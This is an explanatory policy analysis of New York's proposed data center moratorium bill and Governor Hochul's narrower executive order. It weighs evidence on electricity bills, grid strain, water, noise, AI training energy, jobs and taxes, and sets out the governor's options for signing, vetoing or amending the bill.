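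The administration's answer shows that federal inaction on AI models is deliberate rather than an oversight. It does not rebut Mamdani's main complaint, because he thinks the government has a responsibility to protect people from AI companies, and a government can give up a responsibility on purpose.

The day after Hochul announced New York's pause, Trump called it a "terrible decision" and described data centers as "money machines" for the states that have them, according to JNS's *‘Not letting these big corporations call the shots,’ Hochul says*. He also said, wrongly, that Hochul had "terminated all data centers being built or to be built" in the state. Her order only delays some permits for the largest projects.

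Hochul answered that if data centers were really "liquid gold", New Yorkers deserved "more than scraps". Her order declares that everyday New Yorkers should not pay for the grid upgrades that large users need, and Trump's pledge and the act he signed in December have the same purpose. She and Trump disagree about whether construction should wait while the state works out the rules.

### Grounds for a federal challenge

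Trump did not threaten to sue in the remarks JNS quoted. His Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws, but New York's pause would be an awkward target because it applies to buildings rather than AI models. To win on preemption, federal lawyers would need to show that the pause conflicts with a federal law or that Congress meant to take over the subject. The December act makes the second argument difficult because Congress wrote it expecting states to keep regulating data centers.

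Federal lawyers or a developer could also argue that the pause interferes with interstate commerce. Courts are most suspicious of state laws that favor local businesses over those from other states. Both the order and the bill treat New York and Texas developers alike, so that argument looks weak too.

The Clean Air Act may offer a better argument against the bill. It requires agencies to decide within one year on a complete application to build a major new source of air pollution. Ordinary backup generators may not qualify, but a large gas plant beside a data center could. If a developer filed a complete application for such a plant in October 2026 and Hochul signed the bill on 31 December, the federal deadline would pass in October 2027, more than two months before the state pause ended. The order carries less risk of such a conflict because it exempts applications that were complete by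 14 July. Hochul and the legislature could remove much of the risk from the bill by adding a similar exemption.

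## The case for signing: electricity bills, the grid and water

Supporters of the bill argue that large data centers raise other customers' electricity bills, strain the grid, harm local water and air, and disturb neighbors with noise. They say Hochul's order does not go far enough and that New York needs a wider pause and firm rules on costs. The evidence of local harm is strong for some kinds of data center, but the evidence on bills varies by region, and most of New York's recent bill increases have other causes.

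Environmental and consumer groups made much of this case before the order. The New York Public Interest Research Group (NYPIRG, 2026) said on the day the bill passed that data centers were "driving up utility rates all across the nation". On 13 July, Food & Water Watch (2026) and about a hundred other organizations wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill. The groups included Citizens for Lysander, from the town with the 300 MW proposal, and the New York City chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, to which Mamdani belongs.

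Hochul signed her order the next day, so both statements compare the bill with having no state pause. She has since accepted much of the argument. She told ABC News that the scale of the projects helped convince her to "step back and let the state take control", according to WXXI News. Two weeks after the order, French (2026) reported in *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* that lawmakers still wanted a role. They still disagree with Hochul, mostly about what the bill would add.

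### How a data center changes other people's bills

A New York electricity bill has two main parts. The supply charge pays for power plants, and the delivery charge pays for wires, substations and the people who maintain them.

New demand tends to raise the supply charge. The grid operator uses the cheapest available plants first, and the most expensive one it needs sets the price for all of them. When demand grows, a more expensive plant sets the price more often. Plant owners also earn capacity payments for committing to be available when demand peaks, and these payments can jump when spare capacity runs short. All customers pay the higher prices, even if a new data center has paid for all the wires that serve it.

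A new data center can lower the delivery charge, because most of a utility's delivery costs stay the same however much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has to recover $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, charging $100 for each. A 50 MW data center running at full load would buy another 438,000 megawatt-hours a year. If it needed no new equipment, the utility could cut its charge to $95.80, saving the average New York household about $29 a year. If the data center added $60 million a year in costs and everyone shared them, the charge would rise to $101.55 and the household would pay about $11 more. The charge would stay at $100 if the added costs were $43.8 million a year.

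The effect on bills therefore depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for new equipment.

### What studies of prices have found

Studies of the years up to 2024 mostly favor the industry. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, compared states' growth in electricity demand with their retail prices from 2019 to 2024. Prices fell after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest, and generally rose where demand shrank, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. The relationship held in a regression that separated the effects of several factors. This does not prove that growing demand lowered prices, because data centers may choose states where electricity is cheap and supply is easy to expand.

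EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026) compared states' electricity prices in 2015 and 2024 with the growth of their data centers. EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, concluded that the cost of each unit of electricity falls as demand grows. In one of its examples, California added few data centers, but prices there rose 40 percent between 2019 and 2024, mainly because of wildfires.

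The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Have data centers increased the price of electricity* (2026) found no significant correlation between the number of data centers in a state and its electricity prices. This test is weaker because it counts a 2 MW server facility the same as a 300 MW campus.

These results may not hold for the next few years. US data centers used about 76 million megawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 million in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab figures that the institute cites. The lab now expects them to use 9.5 to 15 percent of the country's electricity by the end of the decade (E&E News' *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). Average retail electricity prices rose 2.5 percent faster than inflation in 2025, after years of roughly keeping pace with it (E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace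 inflation as data centers proliferate*). The timing suggests a link, but data centers were only one of many things pushing up costs.

The best evidence that data centers raise bills comes from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM's capacity price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the auction that set the higher price without data center demand and attributed about $9.3 billion of its cost to data centers. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) also linked the jump to growing demand, mainly from data centers, but stressed that several causes interacted.

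Residential electricity bills rose 6 percent nationally in August 2025, but 13 percent in Virginia and 16 percent in Illinois, according to CNBC figures cited in Common Dreams' *Praising Denver and Other Cities for Leading the Way, Sanders Renews Call*. One month of data is not enough to separate the effect of data centers from that of fuel costs or hot weather, though both states are wholly or partly in PJM, where the new capacity prices had taken effect in June.

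Results elsewhere are more modest. According to E3, a Georgia Tech working paper found that rates rose slightly on average in some US counties after their first data center arrived. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that data centers were paying their share under existing rates, but warned that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. NYPIRG's phrase "all across the nation" is therefore too broad, but data centers have clearly raised costs in at least one large region.

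### Which results apply to New York

Like PJM, New York has little spare capacity, so a few large data centers could raise capacity prices sharply. But PJM's auctions cover periods up to three years ahead and include demand from unbuilt data centers. New York's auctions cover six months or less, so a proposed data center that never opens should have little effect on prices.

New York also buys electricity from PJM, so data centers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey can raise New Yorkers' bills. No New York law can prevent that. If a pause in New York sent a project to one of those states, New Yorkers could still feel part of its effect on prices.

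The more favorable findings from Berkeley Lab and EPRI may apply to parts of upstate New York, where hydroelectric and nuclear plants sometimes produce more power than transmission lines can carry south. A data center that used that surplus and paid its share of fixed costs could lower its neighbors' bills.

New York has already faced this problem and tried a moratorium on a small scale. In the winter of 2018, bitcoin mines in Plattsburgh, near the Canadian border, used so much electricity that the city exceeded its allotment of cheap hydropower. It had to buy extra power at market prices, which raised residents' bills. The city paused new mines for up to 18 months, and the Public Service Commission let municipal utilities charge miners a separate, higher rate. Plattsburgh lifted the pause early, in 2019, once it had new rules.

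The economists Matteo Benetton, Giovanni Compiani and Adair Morse later estimated that bitcoin mining raised annual bills across upstate New York by about $79 million for households and $165 million for small businesses. This is the most direct evidence from New York for the supporters' claim, though the mines arrived suddenly and some ran on special allotments of cheap power that a new AI data center might not get. Plattsburgh's experience also supports the bill's combination of a pause followed by separate rates over a pause alone.

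### Why New York's rates have already risen

Food & Water Watch says in its letter that New York's residential electricity rates rose 43 percent between 2020 and 2025. Consumer prices in general rose about 24 percent over those years, so the increase after inflation was about 15 percent. The group claims only that rapid data center construction "would exacerbate this trend", which is more defensible than saying data centers caused it.

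Data centers can explain only a little of the past increase, because so few large ones opened. The large users that started operating in New York over the past decade, mostly cryptocurrency miners, total about 500 MW, which is less than 2 percent of the state's peak demand.

Fuel is a better explanation for higher electricity bills. Gas plants often set New York's wholesale price, and gas became much more expensive in 2022. The state imports all its fossil fuel, which leaves it exposed to events such as the Iran war, according to the Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO's Power Trends Report*. Utilities have also spent heavily on replacing old equipment and preparing for storms, and state regulators have let them recover the money through delivery charges.

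State environmental policy has added to costs too. A 2019 DEC rule required the dirtiest peaking plants, which run when demand is highest, to cut their pollution, stop running for part of the year or close. NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026) describes "noticeable increases in costs" in summer and winter since some of them closed. Supporters of the rule could fairly answer that the plants' pollution also did harm.

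### A tight grid, with or without data centers

Supporters are right that New York's grid is under strain. In NYISO's baseline figures, the summer margin of spare capacity fell from 2,227 MW to 417 MW in less than a decade. One 300 MW data center would use most of what remains.

Plant closures account for much of that decline. Owners have shut 4,400 MW of generation since 2019 and added 2,900 MW. Many of the remaining plants are more than 50 years old and break down more often. When supplies are short, NYISO calls on customers who have agreed to cut their electricity use. It did so 22 times in 2025, up from 4 in 2024. In autumn 2025 it warned of "an era of profound reliability challenges", citing old plants, large new users and the difficulty of building new supply, Smart Cities Dive reported.

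The most urgent problems are downstate. NYISO found that New York City's grid could fall short of its safety standard from summer 2026 and Long Island's from summer 2027. The standard requires the local grid to keep serving customers at peak demand even after losing a major line or plant. To help meet it, two old sets of peaking plants in Brooklyn, Gowanus and Narrows, must stay open although their owner wants to retire them. A data center in western New York would probably add little to a bottleneck in the city.

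NYISO's longer-term forecasts depend more on data centers. Its queue of large projects had grown to 12,670 MW by 1 May 2026, but only one project was under construction. Its forecasters expected no more than about 2,880 MW of that to be on the system by 2040.

That forecast undermines the claim Food & Water Watch and its allies make in the letter that proposed data centers would use twice as much energy as all New York households combined. The claim holds only if developers build nearly everything in the queue, including Micron's chip factories, and run it at full power all year. The 2,880 MW in NYISO's forecast would use about 25 million megawatt-hours a year, roughly half of what households use. That is still a large addition to a grid with so little spare capacity.

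The better grid argument for a pause is that developers can often finish a data center before anyone can build the power plants and lines to supply it, so letting all the data centers connect at once could leave the state short of power. But a year is a short time for building power plants and lines. Since 2019, NYISO has finished its studies of 106 new energy projects with a capacity of 14,285 MW, and only 14 of them are in active construction. NYISO blames financing, supply chains and permits, among other things, and a pause on data centers would not fix any of these.

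Data centers that can cut their power use at critical hours would help more. NYISO found that even modest cuts by large users at those hours would reduce the need for emergency measures, though it expects many data centers to have limited ability to make them. Neither the order's pause nor the bill's would require such cuts, but the lower transmission rate in December's federal act gives data centers a reason to offer them.

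### Water, noise and air

A data center's water use depends on its cooling system as well as its size. A closed loop needs far less water than evaporative cooling, but it usually takes more electricity in hot weather, and the fans that cool its radiators make noise. A rule that limited only water use could therefore increase electricity use and noise.

Data centers vary widely in how much water they use. Google reported that its data centers in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about a billion gallons in 2024, while an air-cooled site in Pflugerville, Texas, used about 10,000. The largest centers can use up to 5 million gallons a day, according to The Nation. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The public learned this only after a newspaper fought for more than a year to obtain the records.

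New York has less direct evidence, and much of it comes from bitcoin mines. Greenidge Generation runs one at a gas-fired power plant on Seneca Lake, where its permit allowed it to take up to 139 million gallons of water a day. That limit isn't directly comparable to the much lower Iowa figures, because the water cooled the power plant rather than the computers, and the plant returned most of it to the lake. The main concern was the heat the returned water added to the lake.

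For most New York towns, the risk from a data center that uses evaporative cooling is to the local water supply. The state as a whole has plenty of water, but a village with a few wells may not. The supporters' claim is therefore strong for a place like Lysander but weak for data centers in general.

Noise is also a local problem, and neighbors cannot easily escape it because the fans run day and night. In North Tonawanda, near Niagara Falls, residents complained for years about the bitcoin mine owned by Digihost, and in 2024 the city adopted a two-year moratorium on new mines. There are no known systematic noise measurements around large AI data centers in New York, and the bill would require DEC to collect them.

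Data centers cause air pollution through backup generators, on-site gas plants, and power plants elsewhere that generate more electricity to meet their demand. The Nation cites a study projecting that US data centers could contribute to about 600,000 asthma cases and 1,300 deaths in 2028. These national figures come from a model and depend heavily on how many data centers open and which power plants supply them.

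The harm from extra electricity demand depends on which power plants supply it. According to NYISO, old gas turbines produced about 2.5 percent of the electricity from New York City's power plants during a three-day heat wave in June 2025, but 28 percent of the plants' nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Extra demand in the city on such a day would do much more harm than the same demand in spring. NYISO estimated that replacing old plants with newer gas units could cut those emissions by more than 85 percent.

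### Mamdani's San Francisco comparison

Mamdani has illustrated AI's energy use by saying that training a version of ChatGPT used as much energy as San Francisco does in three days. The comparison almost certainly goes back to MIT Technology Review, which wrote that training GPT-4 took 50 gigawatt-hours, "enough to power San Francisco for three days". Masley quotes and criticizes the line in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*.

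The comparison is correct for electricity. San Francisco uses roughly 5,000 gigawatt-hours a year, or 13.7 a day, so 50 gigawatt-hours would last it a little over three and a half days. The city's total energy use, including gas for heating and fuel for cars, is much higher.

The 50 gigawatt-hours is an estimate from outside OpenAI, and Social Media Today gives up to 62 for the same model. More recent training runs have used more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours and about 750 million liters of water, based partly on an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up from its previous model.

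| Training run | Estimated electricity | San Francisco's use | New York households for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, lower estimate | 50 GWh | 3.6 days | about 7,300 |
| GPT-4, higher estimate | 62 GWh | 4.5 days | about 9,000 |
| Grok 4 | 310 GWh | 23 days | about 45,200 |

Masley argues that a city's electricity use is a poor comparison, and that it would be fairer to compare against the energy needed to create other products used by hundreds of millions of people. This is a reasonable point about whether AI is worth its energy, but the total electricity use still matters to a town deciding whether its grid can supply a new building, however many people benefit.

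The comparison also leaves out most of what a data center does. A company runs many experiments before a final training run and trains new models afterward. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

Answering users' questions also takes electricity. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimates that a typical query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, though one with 200 pages of text attached could use almost 40. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.3 watt-hours each, those prompts would use 0.75 gigawatt-hours a day and pass the 50 gigawatt-hours used to train GPT-4 in about 67 days. Mamdani's figure is accurate for one training run but understates the energy use of the whole business.

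The original training run took 90 to 100 days, according to Lee, so 50 gigawatt-hours means an average of 21 to 23 MW. The bill, with its 20 MW threshold, would probably have covered a data center built only for that run, but the order, with its 50 MW threshold, would not. Companies now train their leading models at much larger sites, which both measures would cover.

### What companies disclose

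Mamdani's complaint that AI companies reveal too little about the energy and water a query uses was more accurate a few years ago. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain how the company had calculated the figure. Two months later Google published its method and its estimate that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours and about five drops of water. Google's figure leaves out training, and the median doesn't reflect the minority of requests that use far more energy. Neither company's figure covers making videos or running agents that work for hours.

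Several companies also report their total electricity use. Google's data centers used about 30.8 million megawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as in 2020. Meta publishes a metered total for its data centers. These totals combine AI with search, video and social media. The public still relies on outside estimates of the energy used to train GPT-4 and Grok 4.

For New York, figures for each site would be more useful than figures for each query, because a town needs to know how much local electricity and water one data center will use. Google publishes water use by location, but many operators do not. Disclosure of air pollution may be getting worse, since The Nation reports that the Trump administration is trying to end public reporting of data centers' emissions.

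### What the wider pause and a statute would add

Supporters still have to show that the bill would prevent harm that the order would not. Since the order already pauses many of the largest projects, the case for the lower threshold depends on data centers between 20 and 50 MW. The table compares one of these with a 300 MW center like the Lysander proposal. It assumes both use evaporative cooling, average 80 percent of their peak power use and evaporate 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, a common rule of thumb.

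| | 30 MW center | 300 MW center |
|---|---|---|
| Share of New York's 2025 peak demand | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
| Share of the 417 MW summer margin | 7 percent | 72 percent |
| Water evaporated each day | about 270,000 gallons | about 2.7 million gallons |

A single 30 MW center would hardly affect statewide bills or reliability. Several dozen would, but few appear to be planned. The 270,000 gallons of water a center could use each day would supply about 900 homes at 300 gallons per household, a large demand for a village but a very small one for Buffalo. Noise also does not fall in proportion to a center's size, because a smaller building may stand closer to houses. The lower threshold therefore makes most sense as protection for small communities, though it would be unnecessary for a closed-loop center on a suitable site.

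The pause would protect those communities only if better rules were ready when it ended. By requiring such rules, a statute could add more than it does by lowering the threshold. The order leads to a review and proposals that the PSC may not adopt, while the bill would require the state to create separate rates and make large data centers pay to prevent local water shortages.

One of those rules addresses the best-documented way that data centers raise bills. PJM's customers paid more mainly because new demand raised the price of capacity for everyone, which would have happened even if each data center had paid for its own substation. The legislation's yearly adjustment for price increases could help once the new rates are in force. But the PSC would have to estimate each year what prices would have been without the data centers, much as PJM's market monitor did, and the companies paying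 the difference would have good reason to dispute the estimate.

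## The case for a veto and the governor's options

Opponents of the bill argue that a wider pause would deprive New York of construction jobs and tax revenue, send projects to other states and apply to data centers that ordinary businesses depend on. Some also think Hochul's order makes the bill unnecessary. The evidence supports them more on short-term construction work than on permanent jobs or taxes. Besides signing the bill as written or vetoing it, Hochul could sign it after legislators agree to amend it, as New York governors often do.

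### Construction jobs

The building trades object to the moratorium but not to the whole bill. In June, Gary LaBarbera, president of the state Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents 200,000 workers, recognized the bill's strong labor standards but opposed the one-year moratorium, Newsday (2026) reported. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, took the same position in Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. His members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers, and he said of the moratorium, "It doesn't make any sense."

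IBEW Local 43, the electricians' union in Central New York, opposed the bill outright. In a letter to lawmakers, *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation*, its business manager, Alan Marzullo, argued that critics who count only a data center's permanent staff overlook years of work on substations, power lines and energy storage.

He is right that most of the jobs come during construction. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that a typical data center of 250,000 square feet had about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction and about 50 once it was running. In Ilion, a village in Herkimer County, the developers of a 200 MW data center with the same floor area promise more than 1,000 construction jobs and 274 permanent ones, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Those figures cover the whole project,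 including housing and commercial space, so the data center may account for only a small part of the 274.

A pause would delay construction jobs by up to a year but would eliminate them only if the developer gave up or went elsewhere. It would affect few jobs in 2027 because few projects are ready to build. Only one project in the NYISO queue was under construction in May. Assemblymember Scott Gray, a Republican from Watertown who wants a veto, says no large data center can get power in New York in under three years (New York State Assembly's *Assemblyman Gray Calls on the Governor to Veto A11560*). He cites this as proof that the state already reviews projects thoroughly, but it also means that a developer at the start of the process could spend the pause on grid studies and lose little time.

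Gray says the bill would add nearly two years of delay, counting its environmental study and comment period. That estimate is too high, because DEC could issue permits again after one year whether or not it had finished the study.

Gonzalez responded to the unions that data centers create few jobs for the money they cost, and that the state invests in housing and would need workers to improve the grid. This is a fair point about where public money should go, but it doesn't help a pipefitter whose next job would have been building a data center that was ready for construction.

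### Tax revenue and tax breaks

Republican legislators also warned that New York would lose tax revenue. "Will the tax base be built here?" Assemblymember Josh Jensen asked in the floor debate, according to Newsday.

In Virginia's most established data center markets, the audit commission found, data centers provided up to 31 percent of a local government's revenue. Much of this came from a local tax on computer equipment, which is expensive and which companies replace every few years. A New York town can collect property tax on a data center's land and building but not on its servers, so it should expect much less revenue than a Virginia county gets from a similar site.

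Tax breaks reduce the sum further. According to Inside Climate News, the news outlet New York Focus found that a $77 million subsidy for a data center near the New Jersey border had created one permanent job. This is an extreme case, but even if the subsidy had created 50 permanent jobs, each would have cost more than $1.5 million.

New York also exempts internet data centers from some sales tax. The legislature of Niagara County, north of Buffalo, voted unanimously to ask Hochul for an independent audit of the exemption. Legislators are concerned that data centers such as Lake Mariner, in the town of Somerset, wrongly claim the exemption and cost the state and local governments millions of dollars, but the county has not proved this.

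An analyst at Good Jobs First, which tracks such subsidies, told King that several states are reconsidering them. The New York bill would require DEC to report on public money for data centers but would not end any tax break. A town's loss from the pause therefore depends on the deal it would have made. A year's delay would cost a town little if a local agency had already agreed to waive most of the property tax for a decade or more.

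### Whether projects would leave

Industry groups predict that developers will build elsewhere. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said a statewide moratorium would signal that New York was "closed for business". Assemblymember Paul Bologna, a Republican from the Buffalo area, told colleagues that other states were recruiting these projects.

Construction groups made the same prediction about Hochul's narrower pause. Mike Elmendorf, who runs the Associated General Contractors of New York State, told Construction Dive that it "effectively slams the door" on projects and would make large investors more wary of the state. The New York Building Congress said in its *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) that tens of thousands of jobs were at stake. The group released the statement the day Hochul signed the order, before any developer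 could have responded, and named no project that was about to leave.

There is little evidence about what developers have done since, and the best example is a company that stayed. TeraWulf, which wants to turn a former power plant in Lansing, near Ithaca, into a 150 MW data center, was still pursuing the project in September and said the order would not stop it, according to the FingerLakes1.com staff report *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). But a company that has found a way around the pause has no reason to leave, so TeraWulf's decision doesn't show what developers do when a pause stops them.

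Other delays may matter as much. In June the developer of a 300 MW project in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, said its application was on hold because of a backlog at NYISO, but it called the delay temporary and planned to continue. If developers will wait years for a grid connection, many would probably wait another year for a permit, though a company with a choice of sites might use that year to start in Ohio instead. By June, 14 states had considered or were considering a pause, so a developer that left New York could also face one elsewhere.

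Marzullo also warned that a pause encourages developers to rush. The bill's exemption for projects already under construction adds to that incentive, though many developers cannot start construction without the DEC permit they are waiting for.

### Smaller data centers and ordinary business

In May, 21 business, construction and energy organizations signed Capital Region Chamber's *Memo in Opposition to S9144 A10141 data center moratorium* (2026), which opposed the earlier proposal for a three-year moratorium. The signers included the Data Center Coalition, Tech:NYC and the utility National Grid. They pointed out that data centers support remote work, telemedicine, online shopping and banking as well as AI.

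The organizations are right about what data centers are used for, but a pause with a 20 MW threshold would not apply to most of the buildings. Ordinary companies' server rooms and most of Manhattan's shared data centers are far below that size. Existing data centers could also keep running. The organizations' best evidence of efficiency is also out of date. They wrote that computing output rose 550 percent from 2010 to 2018 while data centers' electricity use rose 6 percent, but US data centers' electricity use more than doubled between 2018 and 2023.

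The more serious objections concern the bill's lasting rules, which start at 1 MW and 5 MW. The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, set them out in its memo *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*. It objects to requiring public-works wages on private projects that receive no state or local aid. It also warns that existing data centers may need expensive changes to meet efficiency goals that nobody has written yet. Both complaints are reasonable, although the efficiency goals have no stated penalty.

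The council also fears that the bill would cover large computing projects that are not really data centers. The bill's definition lists types of service and then adds "other related services and functions" for the Public Service Commission to define (New York State Senate). Research facilities controlled by a public research institution would be exempt, but a company whose computing facility fits none of the listed types would have to wait for the commission to decide whether the facility counts as a data center.

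Some of the council's other points are weaker:

- It describes a moratorium on "any state approval". The bill stops only DEC's, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that other state, local and federal approvals could continue.
- It calculates that a 20 MW data center could need more than 500 acres of solar panels. The arithmetic is sound, because panels that average 15 percent of their capacity would need about 133 MW of capacity, at four acres or more per megawatt. But the bill requires on-site renewable power only as far as it is feasible, so no developer would have to build such a farm.
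- It is unsure what happens to a project that has its approvals but hasn't started building. The bill does not cancel permits, so the project could go ahead unless it needed another approval from DEC.

Rockland County, just north of New Jersey, has a dispute over the smaller projects. The data center company DataBank, which signed the May memo, wants to expand in Orangeburg. The county legislature was the first in the state to urge Hochul to sign the bill, according to Food & Water Watch's *Rockland County Legislature Urges Gov. Hochul To Sign AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). An organizer for the group said the bill would pause applications in the county that the order does not cover. But the bill exempts existing data centers and may not apply to an expansion.

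Not all small businesses side with the Business Council. In May, nearly 500 owners signed a letter supporting the three-year moratorium, and some of them were worried about tourism and farming (Food & Water Watch's *Nearly 500 NY Small Businesses Back Statewide Moratorium on AI Data Centers* (2026)). An advocacy group publicized the letter, so the signatures do not show what most small businesses think.

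### Towns and counties that want to decide for themselves

Gray argues that whether to accept a data center is a local decision. He thinks the state should protect ratepayers and the grid and let willing towns go ahead. Three other Assembly members signed his letter to Hochul.

Some upstate counties share his view of local authority but are wary of data centers. On 1 June, St. Lawrence County, near the Canadian border, passed a resolution affirming that local governments decide where data centers go and urging its towns and villages to consider their own moratoriums. A 635 MW proposal in the county, near Massena, includes 316 diesel generators.

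Onondaga County continued its own study of data centers after Hochul announced the state's. County Executive Ryan McMahon wanted a regional view of the area's resources and which of them to offer data centers, according to WRVO's *Onondaga County will go ahead with data center study despite state's about-face* (2026). Several of the county's towns had already frozen construction for a year, and Skaneateles had banned data centers permanently. The county's decision to continue its study does not amount to a request for a veto.

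Other local officials want more help from the state. In Auburn, in the Finger Lakes, city councilors began work on a one-year moratorium after Hochul's order because it still allowed smaller data centers (WRVO's *Auburn lawmakers look at data center moratorium despite state's own 1 year* (2026)). They worried about Owasco Lake, a major source of drinking water. A state pause on data centers of 20 MW or more would ease some of that worry, though it would not cover a 15 MW data center on the lake.

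Supporters answer that local power is worth little without expertise. Gay Nicholson of Sustainable Finger Lakes, which opposes the Lansing project, said volunteer planning board members should not have to take on billionaires and their lawyers. The bill would let those boards still refuse a project and would give them a state study to rely on. Gray's objection holds on one point, because the bill would also make a town that wants a data center wait.

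### Whether the order is enough

The technology industry uses this argument most. Jon Campbell, a reporter for the public radio station WNYC, said technology companies were "kind of okay" with the governor's moratorium but hated the legislature's (WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*). Builders can't easily make the same argument because they condemned the governor's moratorium as well. The Building Congress wanted it eliminated or, at worst, kept short.

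Gray and the Business Council point instead to the Public Service Commission. At Hochul's direction, the commission opened a proceeding in February on how large electricity users connect to the grid and who pays. The Business Council expects that proceeding to produce some of what the bill requires, including financial guarantees and community benefit agreements. The council also calls the bill's pause "delay for the sake of delay" because the environmental report could come out after the pause ended.

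That criticism is correct. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Kelles even welcomed that the order's pause lasts until its review is finished. But her case for the bill doesn't depend on a longer pause. She told French that signing the bill "would put many of these protections into law", whereas the commission may decide not to adopt the rules it is studying.

The federal act of 3 December helps the opponents' case because it already requires new data centers to cover the electricity costs they add. But neither the act nor the order sets binding rules on water rates, community programs or labor standards.

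Gray also offers an alternative, the High-Energy User Act (A11419), which would make large users pay their own costs, require closed-loop cooling and set minimum distances from homes. Its cooling rule would protect village water supplies more directly than a one-year pause. But vetoing the Responsible Data Center Development Act would not enact Gray's proposal.

### Maine's veto

Gray cites Maine as a model. Its legislature passed a moratorium on data centers above 20 MW that would have lasted until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April and legislators failed to override her. Gray describes this as choosing jobs and local control over a "blanket freeze".

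Mills vetoed her state's bill for a narrower reason. She said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government. Her veto is therefore a better precedent for amending New York's bill than for rejecting a moratorium.

Gray's other examples fit less well. As Gray says, Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan has rejected a statewide pause, but the bill that Governor Wes Moore of Maryland vetoed would have required only a study. Hochul differs from all three governors because she has already imposed a moratorium. If she vetoed the bill, her pause on data centers of 50 MW or more would continue.

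### How Hochul can act

After a New York bill passes both houses, it usually waits until the governor's office calls for it as part of a batch, Hughes (2026) explained in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. The legislature passed more than 750 bills in 2026, and Hochul signed about 175 of them between June and early September. She often leaves controversial bills until late in the year. She said over the summer that her office tests bills and talks to the people they would affect before she reviews them.

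Once she has the bill, she has these choices:

| Hochul's choice | Effect on the pause | Effect on the lasting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sign it as it stands | The bill's pause and the order's both apply | They become law |
| Sign it after a deal on amendments | Both pauses apply until the legislature passes the changes | They become law and then change as agreed |
| Veto it | Only the order's pause continues | They fail unless the legislature overrides her |
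| Leave it unsigned | Only the order's pause continues | They fail |

News reports give 31 December as Governor Hochul's deadline to act on the bill. The legislature's two-year term ends that day, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill in 2027 if this one failed. She may have longer, because the state constitution gives a governor 30 days to act after the legislature adjourns. Hochul used that time in January 2023 to veto the Grieving Families Act, a bill on wrongful-death lawsuits that had passed the previous June. If the data center bill reached her in the last days of December, she could probably wait until late January.

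A veto would be hard to overturn. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 100 votes in the Assembly and 42 in the Senate. The bill passed with 102 and 44, two more than an override requires in each house. But legislators would have to return to Albany before their terms ended, and some Democrats who voted for the bill might not vote against a governor of their own party who had just won re-election. If she vetoed it in the last week of December, they would have almost no time to attempt an override.

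### What a chapter amendment could change

New York calls each new law a chapter, and a chapter amendment changes one in ways the governor and legislative leaders agreed on before she signed it. Her lawyers settle the wording with legislative staff, she signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the changes when it returns in January. No court would enforce the deal, but leaders normally honor it because a governor who felt cheated could veto their next bill.

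An amendment could remove almost any part of this bill, but the opponents want different parts removed:

| Possible amendment | Whose objection it would meet | What the bill would still add to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the pause's threshold to 50 MW | Developers of data centers between 20 and 50 MW | A pause on routine DEC approvals, a fixed end date and the lasting rules |
| Drop the pause | The building trades | The lasting rules, including labor standards |
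| Drop the wage and renewable rules | The Business Council, in part | The wider pause, separate rates and community programs |
| Count nuclear power toward the renewable targets | Gray | Everything in the bill, with an easier clean power target |

Dropping the pause would satisfy most of the unions while keeping the wage rules that the Business Council dislikes. The nuclear change looks the easiest to agree on. Hochul is promoting new nuclear plants, and Gray argues that steady customers such as data centers could help finance them. The sponsors could accept this change without giving up the pause or the separate rates.

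The bill takes effect as soon as Hochul signs it, which could delay some developers by a few months even if she and the legislature have already agreed to amend it. If she signed on 31 December after a deal to raise the threshold to 50 MW, DEC could not issue a permit to a 30 MW data center until the legislature passed the amendment, perhaps in February or March.

### The RAISE Act as a precedent

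Hochul used this method in 2025 on the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. The legislature passed it in June, and she signed it in December after negotiating changes to weaken it. Legislators passed those changes in 2026.

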